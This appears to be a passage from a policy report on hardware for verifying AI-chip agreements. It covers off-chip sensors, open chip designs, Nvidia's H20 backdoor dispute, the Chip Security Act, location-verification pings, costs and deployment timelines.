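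Recording network traffic is harder. Harack and colleagues say that using older chips would likely reduce performance most in AI processors and network hardware, and that the difficulty, cost and timing of a large network-monitoring system are still unclear. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, 100,000 accelerators produce about 40 gigabytes of outgoing traffic per second, which would require more than 500 links as fast as Basilisk's. They propose letting each side use fast hardware that the other doesn't trust, so joint production isn't necessary.

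Opinion has shifted towards off-chip devices fairly recently. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumed that verification would use mechanisms built into leading AI chips. But its history of arms control supports starting with something simpler. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. States could similarly start with jointly made power meters and add network recording later.

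### Which parts still need to be open?

A chip's design matters to both sides only if both have to trust the chip. If each side brings its own chip, each can keep its design secret.

| Approach | What both sides need to see | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Matching processors | The shared specification, the comparison circuit and the enclosure | Each bloc's RTL and layout |
| FPGA | The configuration and a way to reproduce it from source | Ideally nothing, though the maker is unlikely to publish the chip's own design |
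| Proof checker | The computation, the proof method and any checker they share | The fast chip's design, and any checker that only one side relies on |
| Secure Gateway Device | The rules for overwriting, timing and hashing traffic | The design of each side's own processors |
| Jointly made sensor | The whole design and the production process | Very little |

Secrecy could even help a state that supplies its own processor, since its rival would have less information for attacking the chip. But a published design would help a state with little chip industry. That state could have an open chip such as OpenTitan made at a foundry it trusted, instead of relying on a major power's processor.

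Outside reviewers matter most for the shared specifications, because a mistake there would affect both sides' hardware. Harack and colleagues point out that even the United States and China could miss a flaw if they developed the equipment by themselves.

Open chip design can help least with the verification facility, where the states would have to use closed accelerators and rely on controlling the chips' connections.

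## Would chip makers and rival governments accept such hardware?

The United States and China have already clashed over chip tracking, a much simpler function than counting operations. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI accelerator that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American proposals to track exported chips, but it offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained a tracker or a remote off-switch.

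Nvidia denied the allegation within days. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argued that any such switch would also give hackers a way in.

Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features as well as "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to the news site Vietnam Star. Beijing might therefore refuse a tracking feature even if the manufacturer documented it in full.

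### Location checks in American law

The American proposals are a response to smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Members of both parties in the U.S. Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which endorsed the bill, says it would require chip manufacturers to adopt technical measures to detect and prevent smuggling. The Senate text suggests these measures could also benefit exporters by allowing "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries.

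Drafts of the legislation have differed on what counts as a check. A July 2025 version in the files of the House Rules Committee accepted on-site audits or certifications by American companies, as well as electronic location checks. An August amendment from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required exported chips to permit location verification within a year of enactment, using technology already feasible. An open design built into the accelerator could not have met that deadline.

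The strictest option is a "ping", which in general works like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Slow network equipment can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. An attacker who had copied the key could still answer from a laptop close to the server.

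The semiconductor industry's main American trade group opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 that month, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bill Foster, one of its Democratic sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

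Nvidia had opposed mandatory tracking hardware, but by then it had built its own tracking software, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia released the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and again denied having a kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits.

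Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Washington research centre, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and notes that Nvidia gave no starting date. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from China, but the checks don't show what a chip is computing. Smugglers are also unlikely to run the software, so the tool would mainly reveal when a chip has gone missing from an approved site.

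By 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, though Congress had not yet passed it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. The version Faisal describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it seems to have kept the softer options.

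Foster wants to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, so whoever issued the licences could stop a chip from working by withholding one. China accused Nvidia of building something similar, though Foster's mechanism would be public.

### What an open H20 could have settled

If Nvidia had published the H20's RTL and firmware in July 2025, Chinese engineers could have searched them for a location or shutdown function and seen which keys the chip accepts for updates. They could also have checked an allegation about a particular function against specific lines of code.

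They could not have confirmed that their chips matched those files. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, and a single microscope would take years to photograph one layer of a chip that size. The layout and cell drawings would have helped, but they contain the foundry's secrets as well as Nvidia's.

A design with no tracker in it would not have ruled out tracking later either. A ping needs only a signing key and a network connection, which any accelerator with remote attestation already has. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a software service, after selling many of the chips it can track. Chinese auditors who inspected a published root of trust would therefore have found that the chip already had most of what a tracker needs.

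Shutdown raises the same difficulty. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware that stops existing accelerators unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation. They also describe rollback protection, which makes a device refuse firmware older than a stored version number. This normally keeps attackers from restoring an old flaw, but it would also keep an owner from undoing an unwelcome update. So even if Nvidia could truthfully say that the H20 has no kill switch today, a Chinese buyer could still worry that a later firmware update would add one.

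Even without open hardware, a data centre can reduce this risk by blocking its chips' outside connections, so that they can't answer a ping or receive a shutdown command, and by declining updates. These precautions wouldn't stop a trojan with an internal trigger, and declining updates would also mean going without security fixes.

Openness would have helped least with the underlying politics. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its regulator had a reason to raise doubts about the H20 whatever the files showed. The dispute also concerned a device that a company from one country had designed and could update, so it is weak evidence about how Beijing would respond to a guarantee processor that Chinese engineers had helped to design and that could not be updated without China's signature.

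### What companies and agencies stand to gain or lose

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple argue for public funding of such hardware in their essay for IFP, an American think tank. They compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers held back because they couldn't tell how far a car had been driven. They think hardware that proved claims about a model would help honest developers as the odometer helped honest sellers. But they don't expect companies to build it on their own, because none has the right mix of skills, money and incentives, and because markets tend to undersupply public goods such as security. They want the work done in the open so that outsiders can test the hardware and come to trust it.

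OpenTitan and Caliptra partly contradict the argument about incentives, because large companies paid for both and published the source code without waiting for a government programme. But those companies wanted roots of trust to protect their own machines. The argument is stronger for a guarantee processor, which would give evidence about its owner to somebody else.

Chip makers have several reasons to resist such hardware. Building the processor into an accelerator would take a lot of help from the manufacturer and might expose proprietary designs, though using a separate block with a published design would limit the exposure. An independent network card with an Interlock might seem safer for Nvidia's secrets, but Nvidia also sells network cards and might not welcome the competition. Foreign buyers who believe that an American agency can locate or disable a company's chips may also prefer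 a competitor's, even if they are slower.

Nvidia's security argument applies fully to secret backdoors but less to a published function that only signs statements, since an attacker who broke it could forge evidence but could not switch anything off. The flexHEG proposals go beyond signing. Ammann and Dalrymple's version would disable a chip after tampering and could change what the chip is allowed to do depending on its location. Nvidia would presumably call some of these functions kill switches, so a verification-only device would be an easier first request.

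Tracking can also bring customers. Vietnam Star quotes a commentator, Olejn, who argues that companies affected by export controls could use Nvidia's system to prove to regulators that their chips are where they should be. If regulators require a check before granting an export licence, a manufacturer may prefer the check to losing the sale. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. This is friendlier than the trade group's position in March, but it does not commit Nvidia to publishing designs.

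Intelligence agencies have a conflict of interest. Their governments need chips that rivals can't subvert, but the agencies gain from foreign chips that they can break into. An agency is unlikely to announce that it prefers exploitable hardware, so the evidence is indirect, such as the suspicions that the NSA put a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. This matters because a treaty would probably rely on the same agencies to test the devices by attacking them before deployment. An agency that found a flaw could report it or keep it for later use. Having agencies from rival states test the same design would help, since each would have to assume that the other might find any flaw it kept secret.

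Critics of surveillance and concentrated power have a good case against some of these mechanisms. Location data reveals where a company keeps its machines, and whoever runs a licensing system may come to use it less sparingly than its founders intended. Publishing the source code would show owners what the operator can do to their chips, but it would not reduce the operator's power.

### What it would cost

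Petrie and Aarne want the hardware to avoid placing a "significant" burden on developers. They roughly guess that the most people would accept is a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulation requires the hardware, and 20 percent if it has high-level support. The real devices could cost more or less than that.

For a data centre that would otherwise cost $10 billion, the three levels come to $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. In Aarne and Petrie's earlier example, a design with duplicate processors and enclosures from rival blocs costs 10 percent as much as the AI chip. Such a design would probably need the high-level support.

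Development would cost far less than deployment. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme costing about $30 million, or 0.3 percent of the price of that one data centre. A government agency could fund competing teams, as DARPA does for the US military, or a single dedicated organisation could do the work. The aim would be a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which is level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Companies would then develop it into a product that follows open specifications.

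### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development. They add two periods together:

- Changing all the leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. This is a rough figure, because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. Some sources say that a major change takes about three years from design to release.
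- After the new generation goes on sale, the old one would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. This figure rests on data from the research group Epoch AI about Nvidia's installed computing power.

The second period is fairly short because the total grows so fast. If the total doubled every year and every added chip were of the new type, the old chips would supply about 15 percent of it after 2.7 years and 7 percent after 3.9. If growth slowed, the old chips would matter for longer. They could also keep running existing models, or training smaller ones, long after leading developers had stopped using them.

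If a manufacturer began active work in January 2027, integrated hardware would be ready between late 2030 and late 2034. If manufacturers first waited for a three-year public programme to finish, the range would move to 2033–2037. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030, but integrated hardware can no longer meet the 2027 date.

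| Option | Time | Chip maker's part | Works with installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Redesigns the accelerator | No |
| Retrofitted device | Shorter, but without a published estimate | Possibly none, though its help would speed things up | Yes |
| Firmware | Among the fastest | Writes or at least signs the update | Yes, on suitable models |
| Software | Among the fastest | Little, if the chip already supports attestation | Yes, on suitable models |
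| Off-chip sensors | Several months for some devices, by Harack and colleagues' estimate | None | Yes |
| Network recorder | A few months for a demonstration, by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate; unclear for a large system | None | Yes |

A retrofitted device could go into an expansion slot. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 racks has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be free. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, so a guarantee processor in one of these slots could in principle inspect the accelerator's work. But Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks this access.

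American export policy strengthens the case for retrofitted and off-chip devices. Another measure bound for the defence bill would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If Chinese developers can't buy the newest American accelerators, a guarantee processor built into those accelerators won't reach their data centres. A power meter or network recorder would work with any accelerators they used.

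### What exists in late 2026

The parts closest to use are those that companies wanted for their own reasons, such as OpenTitan and Fleet Intelligence, which are both in commercial use. OpenTitan is open down to its RTL but doesn't monitor an accelerator. Fleet Intelligence does monitor accelerators, but it runs on closed chips, so a rival state would have to rely on Nvidia.

Work on the guarantee processor itself is at a much earlier stage. ARIA paid for the flexHEG reports, and developers of the idea held a workshop in Berkeley in 2025. The existing power-measuring prototype may help show whether a chip is busy, but it can't reliably count operations or trace which chips contributed to a model. Ansari found no working prototype of flexHEG's main functions in April 2026, and Cankaya and colleagues' network recorder was still a software simulation.

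In a modest but useful next demonstration, a team could put an open guarantee processor beside one commercial accelerator, have it check a small training job, and invite engineers from rival countries to try to forge its report. Ammann and Dalrymple's budget would cover much more than that. A successful test would let Nvidia and the Chinese government raise specific objections to the device, though it would not show that either would accept it.
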